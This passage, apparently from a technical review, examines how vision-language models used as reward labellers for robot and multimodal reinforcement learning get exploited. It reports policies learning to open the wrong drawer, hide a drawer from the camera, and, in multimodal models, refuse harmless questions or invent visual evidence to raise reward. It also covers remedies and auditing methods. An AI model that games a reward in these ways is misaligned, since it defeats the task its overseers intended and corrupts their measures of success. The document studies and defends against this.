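| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 ± 3.2 | +11.1 ± 3.4 |
| Simulator's measure | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |

A researcher who tracked only the success rate would have thought all of these runs were going well. Wrong-drawer failures also rose when Luo and colleagues moved some of the policies to a real robot arm without further training. They went from 8% of 120 trials with the starting policy to 24% with the Robometer policies, compared with 10% for policies that had learned from the simulator's measure.

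The usual accuracy test would not have revealed the problem either. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC for successes against all failures was 0.85. For successes against wrong-drawer failures, it was 0.54, barely better than chance. These failures made up only 17% of all failures, and Robometer easily recognised the rest, most of which had made little progress. The overall figure is a weighted average:

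0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85

Robometer seems to detect that a drawer is opening but ignore which drawer the instruction names. Changing the instruction to "pick up the cup" lowered its average score for successful attempts from 0.68 to 0.01. Changing it to "open the top drawer" raised the score from 0.68 to 0.75, although the robot had opened the middle one.

### Why success can rise first and fall later

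Wrong-drawer failures became more common even though Robometer scored them slightly below successes on average. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, so training replaced low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-drawer failures.

Luo and colleagues explain this with a formula for training with a penalty on moving away from the starting policy. If every attempt of type c earns the same reward r(c), the best policy under that penalty produces the type with probability

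p(c) ∝ p₀(c) × exp( r(c) / β )

where p₀(c) is its starting probability and β is the strength of the penalty. With a strong penalty, which means gentle optimisation, a behaviour becomes more common if its reward is above the average. With a weak penalty, the highest reward wins.

The hidden-drawer example illustrates both stages. Suppose the labeller gives a probability instead of a yes or no, with 0.90 for a success, 0.95 for the trick and 0.36 for any other failure. At the start, the policy succeeds in 5% of attempts and uses the trick in 1%.

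| Optimisation strength (1/β) | Successes | Hidden-drawer trick | Other failures | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% | 94% | 0.39 |
| 5 | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.63 |
| 20 | 65% | 35% | 0% | 0.92 |
| 100 | 3% | 97% | 0% | 0.95 |

The reward rises throughout training, but success rises to 65% and then collapses. Stopping at the third row would give a much better policy than the initial one, but further training would make it much worse.

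*CriticHack* contains real examples of the collapse. In separate drawer experiments, Luo and colleagues froze the policy and trained only a selector that chose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise, each producing different movements. In one run, Robometer's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79, while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54. A selector trained on the simulator's measure succeeded 54 times, so good choices were available. On attempts from these experiments, the success test in Robometer's recipe accepted 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of successes, which is worse than the 95% and 90% in the invented example.

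Luo and colleagues ran 20 such selector experiments, some of which used cube stacking as the task or LIV, an image-text similarity model, as the reward. In 11 of the 20, acting on the wrong object became clearly more common.

In the five drawer runs with Robometer, how well it initially ranked successes above wrong-drawer failures poorly predicted how much those failures would increase (correlation 0.10). The gap between the average score of wrong-drawer failures and the average score of all attempts was a much better predictor (correlation 0.80). The exact figures mean little with so few runs, but the gap also fits the explanation.

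### The nut that never reached the peg

In the nut-assembly experiment, Gumbsch and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. At every step, Qwen3-VL-8B received frames from the attempt so far and output 1 for success or 0 for failure, and this output was the reward. The policy never completed the task in any of five runs, so the rise in its reward came entirely from false positives.

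Unlike in *CriticHack*, a simple accuracy test would have given a warning. On clips cut from expert demonstrations, the model accepted 5.3% of those in which the task was unfinished but only 0.6% of those in which the nut was on the peg, so unfinished attempts were more likely to earn a reward than finished ones. Its balanced accuracy was 0.48, although its low false-positive rate alone would have made it look good.

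Gumbsch and colleagues rewarded every step to make the hacking easy to see, but in their main experiments they gave a single reward at the end of each attempt. Even then, policies trained with the unadjusted model were much weaker than those trained with the true reward.

### When the policy is itself a multimodal model

A policy that writes text can exploit a reward in other ways. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. They compared three automatic rewards. The first scored only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals. The second also checked for keywords from a reference answer. The third added a keyword check meant to reward answers that mentioned what was in the image.

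A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then flagged answers as reward hacking, such as those that refused a harmless question or invented visual evidence. The table gives the share of answers it flagged on questions with a clear right decision.

| Size of the policy | Form only | With answer keywords | With visual keywords too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
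| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less, and checking the answer reduced hacking at every size. Checking for visual evidence slightly increased it each time, probably because a model can mention an object without looking for it. Ambiguous questions also increased hacking. With the visual keyword check, the 2B model's rate rose from 27.7% to 36.7%. Even in the best case, the 32B model with answer keywords, the judge preferred the answer from before reinforcement learning for 26% of questions, although average quality had improved.

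Yao and colleagues argue that training creates new failures as well as preserving old ones. They found that hacking was often more common among answers whose reward had risen than among answers in general. This suggests they may be right, but the measure doesn't show whether the model's earlier answer to the same question also involved hacking.

The hacking rate also depended on the algorithm, at least under an extreme reward that gave +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. GRPO's rate was 48–53% across model sizes, and that of RLOO, a related algorithm, was 67–68%. The rate for a third algorithm, DAPO, was 67% with the 2B model and 46% with the 8B model. GRPO was also the slowest to raise the reward at 2B, so it may have hacked less there partly because it had optimised less. GRPO did not prevent hacking in *CriticHack*, where the selector that opened the wrong drawer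 54 times was trained with it.

A VLM judge seemed to check visual evidence better than visual keywords did. On questions about charts, adding its check lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. However, the keywords were used on a different task, and the same VLM gave the training reward and judged the result, so the policy may have learned only to satisfy that judge.

A reward for the final answer can also leave mistakes in the reasoning uncorrected. In *ContextRL* (2026), a reward model with access to extra context checked about 230,000 responses from one round of multimodal training. In 8.9% of them, the answer matched the reference but the reasoning contained an error.

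### What differed when training worked

The best comparison comes from *CriticHack*'s stacking task, because the robot, reward model and algorithm stayed the same. The robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. Its starting policy mostly picked a cube by position, and Robometer tended to score a stack higher when the cube came from one of the two positions, whether it was the red cube or the decoy.

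Luo and colleagues predicted before training that this would cause hacking in only one of three set-ups, the one with a near-red decoy in the favoured position. The share of attempts that stacked the decoy in that set-up rose from 20% to 69%. In the second set-up, the target stood in the favoured position, and in the third, training also included a blue decoy, which Robometer distinguished from the target more easily. Decoy stacks fell from 18% to zero in both of these set-ups, and success rates reached 88% and 84% respectively. Robometer also missed the colour difference between the target and the near-red decoy in the second set-up, but its position bias happened to favour the target.

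RoboReward 8B also has a mixed record. Policies trained with it learned to open the wrong drawer in *CriticHack* but improved greatly on a real robot in Lee and colleagues' tests. This may be because the real-robot policies were optimised less, with roughly a hundred practice attempts compared with 5,040 in *CriticHack*. The layout of the scene may matter as much, since a policy can't learn to open the wrong drawer if no other drawer is within reach.

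Learning from a VLM's rewards is harder when the policy starts with random movements and no demonstrations, because it produces many kinds of failure before its first success. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, tested this on 40 unfamiliar tasks. They report that policies quickly found behaviours that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro overrated, and that policies learned fewer than 10 tasks with rewards from any existing model they tried, including Robometer and RoboReward. Policies learned 24 tasks with rewards from their own model, SOLE-R1, which writes out what has changed since the previous step and then scores progress.

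SOLE-R1's training data may explain part of the difference. Schroeder and colleagues added random movements to simulated demonstrations and reversed parts of real videos so that the robot appeared to undo its work. This gave the model many examples of lost progress, which are rare in ordinary demonstrations. But the model was also trained in spatial reasoning and in comparing images over time, so the overall result doesn't isolate the effect of the examples of lost progress.

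A general VLM without extra training can work too. Gumbsch and colleagues used demonstrations to refine the instruction given to Qwen3-VL-8B. A real robot trained with the model's rewards then learned to put a lid on a pot about as well as it did with the true reward. With the original instruction, the model labelled many failures as successes, and the policy was substantially weaker.

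## Ways to make the labels more reliable

Researchers can train the labeller on scored robot videos, change its visual and text inputs, or change how the policy uses its labels. Training the labeller takes the most work, and the evidence about it is the most contradictory.

### Failures made from successes

Most robot recordings show successes, so Lee and colleagues added artificial failures to RoboReward's training data, using the same kinds as in their test. They took up to 1,200 successful demonstrations from each dataset in Open X-Embodiment and changed the instruction or cut the video short at an early, middle or late point. A VLM then checked every example and rejected those whose score did not fit the rubric. Turning successes into failures is the reverse of hindsight experience replay, an older technique that relabels failed attempts as successes at some other task.

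The pipeline's output and scored attempts from RoboArena together provided 45,072 training examples. The pipeline needs several model calls per example, which is too slow to use during reinforcement learning, so Lee and colleagues used the examples to train Qwen3-VL to give a score in one step. The 8B model's mean absolute error fell from 0.89 to 0.67, but on RoboArena's natural attempts it fell only from 0.85 to 0.77.

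The researchers also trained the 4B model on parts of the data. These are its errors on the 1-to-5 scale:

| Training data | All datasets | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3-VL) | 1.03 | 0.93 |
| Successful demonstrations and RoboArena | 1.45 | 0.80 |
| The same, with changed instructions | 1.08 | 0.81 |
| The same, with changed instructions and shortened videos | 0.85 | 0.81 |

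Training without artificial failures made the model worse overall than no training, probably because it learned to give a 5 to almost anything that looked like a demonstration. Adding examples with changed instructions brought the error back to about where it started. The model improved on the original only after training also included shortened videos.

On RoboArena, the artificial failures made no difference, and all of the improvement came from training on RoboArena's own attempts. The pipeline that made the artificial failures also made most of the failures in RoboRewardBench, so part of RoboReward's lead on that test may come from having trained on failures made the same way.

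The training corrects mistakes in how a model matches a video to an instruction and a scale. It probably improves perception less, because Lee and colleagues left the vision encoder unchanged. If the encoder's output omits the gap between a peg and the bottom of its hole, later layers cannot recover it.

### Learning from pairs of attempts

Real failures are hard to use for training because someone has to decide how much progress the robot had made at each moment. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing attempts, since a failed attempt is clearly worse than a successful one at the same task even if nobody has scored it.

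Their model, Robometer, is the one that rewarded wrong-drawer failures in *CriticHack*. It starts from Qwen3-VL 4B and learns from more than a million recordings of 21 types of robot, as well as people. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

L = L_progress + L_preference + L_success

For a successful demonstration with T frames, the progress target at frame t is t/T, and only the last frame counts as a success. The preference loss penalises the model for choosing the worse of two videos. Some pairs contain a success and a failure, or attempts with different amounts of progress. Others match a video of the right task with one of a different task, whose progress target is zero. The rest match a normal demonstration with a version in which part of the video runs backwards, so the robot appears to undo its work. Both videos always have eight frames, so the model cannot use length as a clue.

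After training, Robometer needs only one video and returns a progress score and a probability of success for each frame. Liang and colleagues used recordings from six new scenes to test the effect of the comparisons. The middle column below shows how well the model ranks failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Training | Order of frames within a success | Ranking of attempts | Average reward gap between success and failure |
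|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, but no failures | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failures | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The comparisons doubled the ranking score but hardly changed how well the model ordered frames. This is more evidence that a model can follow a successful attempt without being good at recognising failure. When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on RoboReward's data, its ranking score was 0.55, compared with 0.50 for RoboReward 4B and 0.47 for RoboReward 8B. So the method helps a little by itself, and the larger dataset adds more.

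Robometer's rewards also worked better on a real robot that had to put a bowl on a table. The robot's success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer's rewards and to 55% with RoboReward 4B's, over 20 trials each. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot had picked up the wrong object.

Robometer's pairs with different tasks should reduce that error, but the *CriticHack* results show they do not eliminate it. A random video of another task usually differs in almost every way, so the model probably gets little training in distinguishing two drawers of the same cabinet. Liang and colleagues say Robometer can also miss failures that depend on contact forces or an unstable grasp until the effect becomes visible.

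### Time as a free label

In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use labels that take even less work to produce. They took 11 evenly spaced frames from each demonstration and labelled them 0.0, 0.1 and so on up to 1.0. They then trained three separate versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on the labelled frames, one to estimate progress, one to pick the later of two frames, and one to decide whether the task was complete.

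The progress model's average error fell from 0.38 to 0.30, which is still larger than the 0.27 that always answering 0.5 would give if all 11 labels were equally common. The completion model's accuracy barely changed, from 69.2% before training to 69.4% after. A model trained on time labels learns what tends to come later in a demonstration, but the labels contain little information about attempts that run to the end and fail.

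In simulated reinforcement learning, the progress model raised a policy's success rate from 55.6% to 58.9%, close to the 60.7% reached with the simulator's own reward. Robometer reached 57.4%, while RoboReward 8B lowered the rate slightly to 53.4%. The experiment queried every model once every ten steps, although RoboReward was built to score whole attempts. Summing the outputs of Wu and colleagues' three models gave 55.3%, no better than the starting policy. The comparison model's output is −1 or +1, while the others lie between 0 and 1, so it may have dominated the sum. Each result comes from one training run, and most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

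The real-robot results are clearer. Training made the scores more dependable across tasks, though not better on every one. Wu and colleagues recorded 60 attempts at each of four tasks and used the progress scores to decide which attempts the policy should imitate, and how strongly. With the trained model's scores, success rose on every task, for example from 47% to 62% on opening a drawer. With the original Qwen3-VL's scores, success on the drawer fell from 47% to 18%. On pulling a tissue from a box, however, the original model's scores raised success from 8% to 95%, compared with 88% for the trained model's.

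### Why specialists can lose to the models they came from

These gains are hard to square with FailBench. Navasardyan and colleagues compared five specialists with the general models from which their developers had trained them, and every specialist had a lower balanced accuracy:

| Specialist | After specialist training | Original model |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
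| ViFailback 8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC 7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense 3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

The differences for Guardian and FailSense are negligible, but the other three clearly got worse.

Familiarity with the data explains part of this. Guardian was much better than its original model on its creators' own data and worse elsewhere. RoboReward shows a weaker form of the same pattern. It matched its original model on clips from RoboRewardBench and RoboArena, the two sources related to its training data, but averaged 0.60 against the original's 0.67 on the other eleven. Its largest drop, from 0.67 to 0.48, was on a mix of simulated attempts from Meta-World and LIBERO. This fits the results Gumbsch and colleagues got when they trained policies in Meta-World. Policies trained on RoboReward's scores had no meaningful success, while those trained on plain yes-or-no verdicts from the original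 Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded on some tasks.

RoboFAC 7B needs another explanation, because it scored lower than its original model even on RoboFAC's own videos (0.53 against 0.68). Its published accuracy of 80.6% is only 0.9 points above what it would have scored by answering "failure" every time, because 79.7% of the attempts in that test were failures.

The form of the answer also matters, since RoboReward was trained to give graded scores and FailBench tests yes-or-no verdicts. RoboReward's mistakes on FailBench suggest that it was often too strict. ViFailback, which answers "failure" to almost everything, also made at least 59% of these mistakes, so most of the shared mistakes must be missed successes. A more lenient cut-off might recover some of them, but it could not fix the model, because RoboReward also accepted all 30 scripted kitchen failures as successes.

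Specialists do better on tests of progress. On Liang and colleagues' ranking test, both RoboReward models scored far above GPT-5 mini, which reached 0.19 when it scored shuffled frames. The researchers also tested failure detection on 100 attempts in new scenes, using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. RoboReward 4B averaged 0.74 and GPT-5 mini 0.33. The researchers detected failures by looking for irregularities in frame-by-frame scores, which suits a model trained on shortened videos. They did not ask for a verdict, so the result need not contradict FailBench.

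In paraphrase tests, Jeung and colleagues found trained reward models more stable than general ones, but a model can be stable without being accurate. RoboFAC 7B, for example, answers "failure" to nearly everything, so it would rarely change its answer if the instruction were reworded.

The evidence therefore favours a specialist model for graded scores on robots and scenes like those in its training data, and a strong general model for verdicts in new settings. Someone who has collected their own robot's failures can also train the specialist further on them. Liang and colleagues adapted Robometer to RoboFAC's attempts on a single GPU, which raised its ranking score there from 0.44 to 0.79. The original Qwen3-VL 4B reached only 0.07 with the same training, so training on RoboFAC worked better after general reward training.

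### Cropping and voting

Cropping the video to the area that determines the outcome needs no training. In their experiments, Navasardyan and colleagues gave the model that drew a box around this area only four frames and the instruction. They did not crop images from moving cameras, such as one on the robot's wrist.

Cropping raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by 2.3 points overall, correcting 223 verdicts but making 160 correct ones wrong. It helped most where a small object decided the outcome in a wide scene, with gains of 10.7 points on a set of simulated attempts and 7 on RoboArena. Accuracy fell by 4.5 points on PhAIL's bin-to-bin transfers. The gain also depends on the quality of the crop box. Gemma-4-31B improved by 1.9 points with boxes from Gemini, but by only 0.7 with its own.

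Cropping reduces errors caused by irrelevant parts of the picture, but it can't add detail that the camera missed or correct a model's bias towards labelling attempts as successful. Gemini recognised 17 of the 30 kitchen failures with the full picture and 15 with the cropped one.

A majority vote among several models should remove mistakes that only one of them makes. The three best detectors in FailBench had balanced accuracies of 0.77, 0.75 and 0.69. If their errors were independent, a vote would score about 0.83. The actual vote scored 0.78, while the best single model in that comparison scored 0.76 at about a third of the cost.

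Voting among the three models corrects fewer errors than it would if their errors were independent, because they often fail on the same videos. All three misjudged 134 of the 2,197 attempts, compared with about 40 expected from independent errors. On contact-rich assembly, the vote scored only 0.55. A policy trained on the vote can also exploit any mistake that two of the three models share.

### Rewriting the instruction

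An instruction such as "pick up the can and place it in the bin" leaves the VLM to decide what counts as placed. Demo2Reward, the method Gumbsch and colleagues used to refine instructions, fills in these details automatically. It needs 3 to 10 successful demonstrations and a person who marks the moment at which each one succeeds. The method then works as follows:

1. It cuts each demonstration after every step, so a recording with 100 steps becomes 100 clips, most of which show an unfinished task.
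2. The labeller judges the clips using the current instruction.
3. A second VLM receives a demonstration and some of the labeller's mistakes, and proposes a new instruction.
4. The system keeps the new instruction if it scores better on the clips, and repeats the process 100 times.

The score is

share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted

Because of the small weight, false positives lower the score far more than false negatives do, and an instruction that makes the labeller reject everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. Gumbsch and colleagues found that a search that reaches such an instruction rarely finds a better one, so they ran several searches from different starting points and kept the best result. Each search takes between 1.5 and 4 hours but doesn't slow the labeller afterwards.

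On a task in which the robot moves a can, the model accepted every finished clip and 26.1% of unfinished ones when given the original instruction. With the best new instruction, it accepted 68.8% of finished clips and no unfinished ones. The new instruction has slightly lower balanced accuracy (0.84 against 0.87), but it is much better for a policy that rarely succeeds. If these rates also applied to a policy that succeeds in 5% of its attempts, only 17% of the "success" labels from the original instruction would be right, compared with all of those from the new one. For a policy that succeeds 90% of the time, the original would be better, since it would lead to about 3% of attempts being mislabeled, compared with 28% for the new one.

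The new instructions raised the policies' success rates on four Meta-World tasks by up to 40 percentage points compared with the original instructions. On one task, the success rate came close to that reached with true rewards. On the real robot that put a lid on a pot, the gain over the original instructions was about 20 points after 100 attempts.

Some of the new instructions are odd. One describes a blue stick as red, apparently because the gripper changes how the stick looks to the model. Such an instruction can work well for one model and camera but fail when either changes, and Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the method can overfit in this way. The method also learns only from successful attempts that are not yet complete. It can therefore teach the labeller not to accept a can that is still in the air, but it gets no examples of a robot picking up the wrong can.

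### Shaping that preserves the best policy

The remaining remedies accept that some labels will be wrong and try to limit the damage. Müller and Kudenko give the VLM a smaller role. The real reward r still comes from somewhere else, and the VLM only helps the policy find it. Their method, VLM-PBRS, uses VLM preference labels to learn the potential Φ for potential-based shaping, so that the policy receives

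r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from state s to state s′. Over an attempt with T steps, the extra terms add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel, so if the final state's potential is set to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on where the attempt started, so it changes every policy's total by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking.

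If Φ is 0 at the start and wrongly 0.9 when the robot hides the closed drawer from the camera, then with γ = 1 the robot gains 0.9 when it blocks the view, gets nothing for keeping it blocked, and loses 0.9 when the attempt ends. Hiding the drawer therefore earns nothing in total, while opening it still earns the real reward. BIMI also limits the harm from false positives, by making rewards rarer, but it offers no such guarantee.

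Müller and Kudenko keep Φ between 0 and 0.9, below the real reward of 1 in their tasks, so that reaching the goal always earns a positive reward. They compared their method, VLM-PBRS, with one that adds the preference-trained reward to the real one. On all five simulated tasks, agents learned faster with VLM-PBRS than with the real reward alone. Adding the rewards helped on two tasks and interfered with learning on the other three.

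On two further tasks, VLM-PBRS did slightly better than the real reward alone even though the VLM's labels were no better than guessing, perhaps because the changing potential encouraged exploration. The VLM's accuracy was 0.477 on opening a drawer and 0.485 on opening a door. The researchers also replaced the VLM on the door task with an artificial labeller of fixed accuracy and trained 20 policies at each accuracy level. Policies learned clearly faster at accuracies of 0.6 and above, and they eventually learned the task even when every label was wrong.

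The guarantee covers which policy is best but not how long an algorithm will take to find it. A bad potential can waste thousands of attempts, which matters more on a real robot than in a simulator. The method also needs a correct signal of success, which the simulator supplied in these experiments. If a VLM provides that signal as well, its false positives enter r, and the shaping formula doesn't correct them. A sensor or a person who checks only the end of each attempt would avoid this problem.

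### Learning from preferences without a reward model

A reward model adds errors of its own to the VLM's, and the algorithm that learns from it can add more. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* removes both steps. Its method, PLARE, takes pairs of short segments from a fixed dataset and shows Gemini the first, middle and last image of each. Gemini describes and compares them, then chooses the segment that does the task better. PLARE adds up how likely the policy was to take the recorded actions in a segment σ:

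S(σ) = α Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

and minimises

L = −log [ exp(S(chosen)) / ( exp(S(chosen)) + exp(λS(rejected)) ) ]

where α and λ are constants. This has almost the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss, but the policy's own probabilities take the place of a reward model's scores. Training makes the actions in the chosen segment more likely relative to those in the rejected one.

The experiments used 2,500 simulated attempts per task, about half of them successful, and 10,000 comparisons. PLARE reached an average success rate of 70.0%, compared with 61.7% for RL-VLM-F with the same preferences and 51.9% for plain imitation. With correct preferences, the same algorithm reached 78.3%.

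| Task | Gemini's preferences that were right | Success with Gemini's preferences | Success with correct preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 70% | 84.9% | 87.0% |
| Sweep a puck into a hole | 69% | 65.5% | 84.0% |
| Slide a plate | 81% | 58.7% | 57.0% |
| Open a door | 70% | 70.9% | 85.0% |

The labels were about equally accurate on both tasks, but label errors lowered performance by 2 points on the drawer and 18 on the puck. Which comparisons are wrong evidently matters as much as how many are wrong, and the same is true of success verdicts.

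To reduce noise, the system also discards pairs that Gemini rates as equal, which raised success by 1 to 5 points, and uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it is less likely to memorise individual labels. The best amount of dropout differed from task to task, and the results above use the best setting for each. They therefore probably overstate PLARE's performance a little, since someone who could not measure true success could not choose the setting this way.

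PLARE avoids the errors that a reward model would add, but it cannot detect consistently wrong preferences. If Gemini always labels a gripper near the puck as better than one that has just pushed the puck into the hole and moved away, the policy learns to keep the gripper near the puck.

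## How to check the labels before and during training

None of these remedies works everywhere, and some helped on one set of recordings but did harm on another. Anyone who wants to train on a VLM's labels therefore has to test the labeller on their own robot, camera and task. It makes sense to start with checks that need only a few hundred recorded attempts and leave those that involve training until last.

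### Collecting and labelling rollouts

The test rollouts should come from the policy that will learn from the labels, because accuracy depends on whose attempts the VLM judges. For *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), researchers had VLMs classify the outcomes of 200 rollouts from each of three robot policies. Gemini 3.1 was right about 63% of one policy's rollouts but only 47% and 44% of the others'. (The models had to work out why an attempt succeeded or failed, so 50% is not chance here.)

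A policy that succeeds 5% of the time produces about 10 successes in 200 rollouts, and probably few near misses. A researcher can add attempts by a better policy or a human operator, or stop good attempts just before the end. The researcher should count labeling errors on these additions separately, since staged mistakes may be easier to spot than natural ones.

The true outcomes must come from a source other than the VLM, ideally a sensor that measures the goal directly, such as how far a drawer has opened. Without such a sensor, two people should label the same videos independently, with "unclear" as an option and without seeing the VLM's answers. Only one person labelled the public videos in the RoboJev tests, so Chen could not measure how often a second person would disagree.

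Raw agreement can be misleading when most attempts fail. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people each call 90% of attempts failures, they would agree on 82% by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a κ of 0.44. With a κ that low, the definition of success needs work before anyone can fairly test a VLM against it. Even when two people agree perfectly, they can both make the same mistake, such as seeing a hand in front of an object and labeling it a grasp. A second camera view makes this less likely.

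### Counting both kinds of error

The next step is to count false positives among the failures and false negatives among the successes, and to give each rate an interval. The Wilson interval works well for small samples. If a share p̂ of n attempts has the wrong label, the 95% interval is

( p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96

| Failures checked | False positives | 95% interval for the false-positive rate |
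|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 2.8% to 30.1% |
| 100 | 10 | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| 400 | 40 | 7.4% to 13.3% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% to 3.7% |

The width of the interval matters in practice, because a test with 100 failures can't distinguish a false-positive rate of 5.5% from one of 17.4%. Suppose a labeller accepts 90% of successes and the policy succeeds in 5% of its attempts. About 46% of the "success" labels are right at the lower rate, but only about 21% at the higher rate.

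The intervals also assume that the attempts are independent. A hundred rollouts from nearly the same starting position contain less information than a hundred varied ones. Rare errors are also easy to miss. If a trick makes up 4 in every 1,000 failures, a sample of 100 failures has a 67% chance of not including it.

### Comparing with trivial answers

A score means little until someone compares it with what a labeller could get without watching the video. RoboFAC-7B's published accuracy of 80.6%, for example, barely beats answering "failure" every time. To explain how the same model could have a balanced accuracy of only 0.53, Navasardyan and colleagues took the shares of failures and successes that it recognised in their balanced sample (100% and 6.7%) and applied them to the original mix of 960 failures and 244 successes:

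(960 × 1.00 + 244 × 0.067) / 1,204 = 0.81

The published result and the near-chance result therefore reflect the same behaviour. The test set for another specialist, ViFailback, has 445 failures and 55 successes, so a model that always answered "failure" would score 89%. ViFailback's base model has a published score of 90% on that test set.

The opposite bias, labeling every video a success, can also produce a respectable score. In a pilot test for VISOR, Saurabh and colleagues found that four open models did this with robot videos, which gave them perfect recall and an F1 score of 0.667 even though they identified none of the failures.

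For graded scores, the equivalent comparison is a labeller that always gives the most common score. Two other useful comparisons are the real labeller run without the video and a prediction based only on the length of the recording, because failures often run until the time limit. A labeller that beats all of these is using the images, but it may still make errors that a policy can exploit.

### Sorting the failures by type

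To find exploitable errors, a researcher has to separate the failures by what the robot did. Luo and colleagues propose a check in *CriticHack*, where policies learned to open the wrong drawer. The researcher runs the starting policy once, sorts its attempts into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures, and scores them all with the reward model. A type of failure is a warning sign if its average reward is higher than that of the attempts it could replace. In the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure could replace any other attempt, so the researcher compares its average reward with the average for all attempts.

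Luo and colleagues used the check in nine studies, and it correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase in all of them. They made seven of the predictions before training. The check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. On videos of the real robot, Robometer gave the starting policy's wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all of that policy's attempts, so the check would have given a warning there too.

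When the check gives a warning, the reward has to change, because gentler optimisation only slows the problem. In simulation, Luo and colleagues moved every object the instruction did not name back to its starting position, re-rendered the images and scored the new ones with Robometer. In the stacking set-up where the policy had learned to stack the decoy, training with the new reward had eliminated decoy stacks by the end and raised success from 19% to 82%.

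The check covers only the types of failure that someone has defined and that the starting policy already produces, so it misses any new types that training creates.

### Changing the input and testing calibration

The same rollouts can show how much the labels depend on arbitrary choices, such as the wording of the instruction, the order of images in a comparison and the camera used. The researcher varies these and compares the share of verdicts that change, in either direction, with the share that change when the same query is repeated. This test can't detect a stable error, such as always answering "failure".

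If the system uses probabilities or a threshold, developers need to fit them on one set of rollouts and test them on another. The two sets should come from different recording sessions so that near-identical attempts do not end up in both. RoboJev's calibration error was about five times as large in unfamiliar settings as on the familiar robot, and Chen recommends choosing the threshold with labelled examples from the new setting.

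Choosing a prompt needs separate data for the same reason. If 20 prompts are each 80% accurate and make independent errors, the best one will score about 87% on 100 rollouts by luck. Real prompts share many errors, so the effect is usually smaller, but the best prompt's score will still tend to be too high. A result on the separate data applies to the current policy and can become outdated as the policy changes.

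### A small training trial

More accurate labellers produced better policies in the *RoboReward* simulations, but testing a labeller on recorded rollouts cannot show which of its errors a policy will learn to exploit. A short training trial can reveal some of them by comparing a policy trained on the VLM's labels with one trained on true outcomes, using the same starting point, algorithm and number of attempts. In offline learning, the trial should include a third policy trained on random labels, because a policy may do well there even without useful rewards.

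The trial is more informative if it optimises harder than the planned run. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes an extreme version for language models. One model trains against a frozen reward model to find answers that the reward model overrates, while another learns to recognise those answers. In the real run, the second model reduces the reward for suspicious answers.

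Small trials also need enough evaluation attempts. Navasardyan and colleagues note that researchers typically compare robot policies on 20 to 30 real attempts, which is too few. If one policy succeeds in 12 of 20 attempts and another in 16, the 95% intervals for their success rates overlap, at 39–78% and 58–92%. A small trial that ends without reward hacking shows only that the policy did not find an exploit in that many attempts.

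### Auditing fresh rollouts

Once the real training starts, the test set goes out of date, so people or sensors must keep checking new attempts. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training language models as agents, describes regular audits throughout training to catch any shortcuts the policy discovers that earlier screening missed.

An audit needs a random sample of fresh rollouts, which gives an unbiased success rate, and a sample of the highest-scored ones, where exploited errors are most likely to appear. Simply pooling the two gives a wrong answer. Suppose an auditor checks 50 of the 100 highest-scored rollouts and finds 30 successes, then checks 50 of the other 900 and finds 5. The pooled success rate is 35%, but weighting each group by its size gives

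0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.15

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, show that this weighted estimate is valid even if the scores used to form the groups are badly calibrated, as long as the auditor samples at random within each group. But checking equal numbers from groups of very different sizes makes the estimate less precise. When they used 200 human labels to estimate GPT-5.5's accuracy on exam questions, the typical error was 4.6 percentage points with equal numbers per group and 2.5 points with numbers proportional to group size. For a robot, it therefore makes sense to draw most audits at random and add a smaller number from the highest-scoring labels.

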